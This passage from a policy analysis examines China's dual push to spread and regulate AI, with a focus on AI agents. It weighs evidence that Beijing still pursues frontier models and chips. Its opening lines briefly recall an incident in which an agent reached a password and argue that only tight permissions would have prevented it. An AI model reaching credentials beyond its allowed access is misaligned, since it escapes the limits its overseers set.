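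Both warnings support the demand for traceable actions. A record of those actions is useful after an accident, but only tight permissions would have kept the agent away from the password.

### Promoting and regulating at once

Chinese policy now stresses both applying and regulating AI, according to a study from the China Internet Network Information Center. Wang Changqing, who runs the centre's work on policy and international cooperation, presented it on 29 September 2026 (China Daily, *AI focus shifts to application and regulation*, 2026). He said the authorities had produced about 20 AI regulations since June 2025. The study found that about 76 percent of users mainly use AI to ask questions.

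The policies on agents fit that description well. But China Daily overstates the contrast with an earlier focus "solely on technological development", because the generative AI rules date from 2023. The centre belongs to the Cyberspace Administration, so the study is partly the regulator's account of its own work.

### Spreading AI or racing to the frontier

Some analysts think these policies aim to spread AI through the economy rather than race to build the most capable systems. Geopolitechs describes China's approach to agents as "deploy first, govern along the way", and argues that Chinese officials care more about practical use and social order than about distant superintelligence. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society reports that Xi Jinping's speech at the Shanghai conference had two main themes, the benefits of spreading AI and the need to keep it safe. The national targets for agents also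 fit this view. They concern how many agents there are or how widely people adopt them, and none requires a Chinese model to match the best American one.

There is also plenty of evidence that the state still wants the most capable systems. The State Council called for new model architectures, better AI chips and very large computing clusters in the same document that set the adoption targets. On the day of the Work Report, the legislature received a draft national plan for 2026 to 2030 that includes exploring paths to artificial general intelligence, according to Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). Alvin Graylin, Triolo's colleague, reports that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and that its valuation depends on expected long-term state support. Chinese developers still train their leading models largely on Nvidia's most advanced chips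 in foreign data centres, a difficult arrangement that they would have little reason to maintain if they had stopped pursuing the most capable systems.

Agents have become a matter of national security. In April the government blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, which makes a general-purpose agent, and ordered the parties to undo the deal. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* takes this as a sign that Beijing now considers agents strategically sensitive. If the government cared only about spreading AI, it would have less reason to object to a foreign owner, as long as Chinese customers could use the product.

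Adoption is the goal for which officials have set percentages and deadlines, but they also continue to support frontier models and chips. Saying that China has chosen diffusion in place of the frontier therefore overstates the case. The two aims also overlap. Graylin found that Chinese laboratories define artificial general intelligence as AI "smart enough to do human work", which comes close to describing a very good agent.

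The aims conflict mainly when chips are scarce, so the clearest evidence of the state's priorities would be how it divides its own computing power. The communications plan provides for both very large clusters and inference centres wherever users need them, but does not prioritise either.
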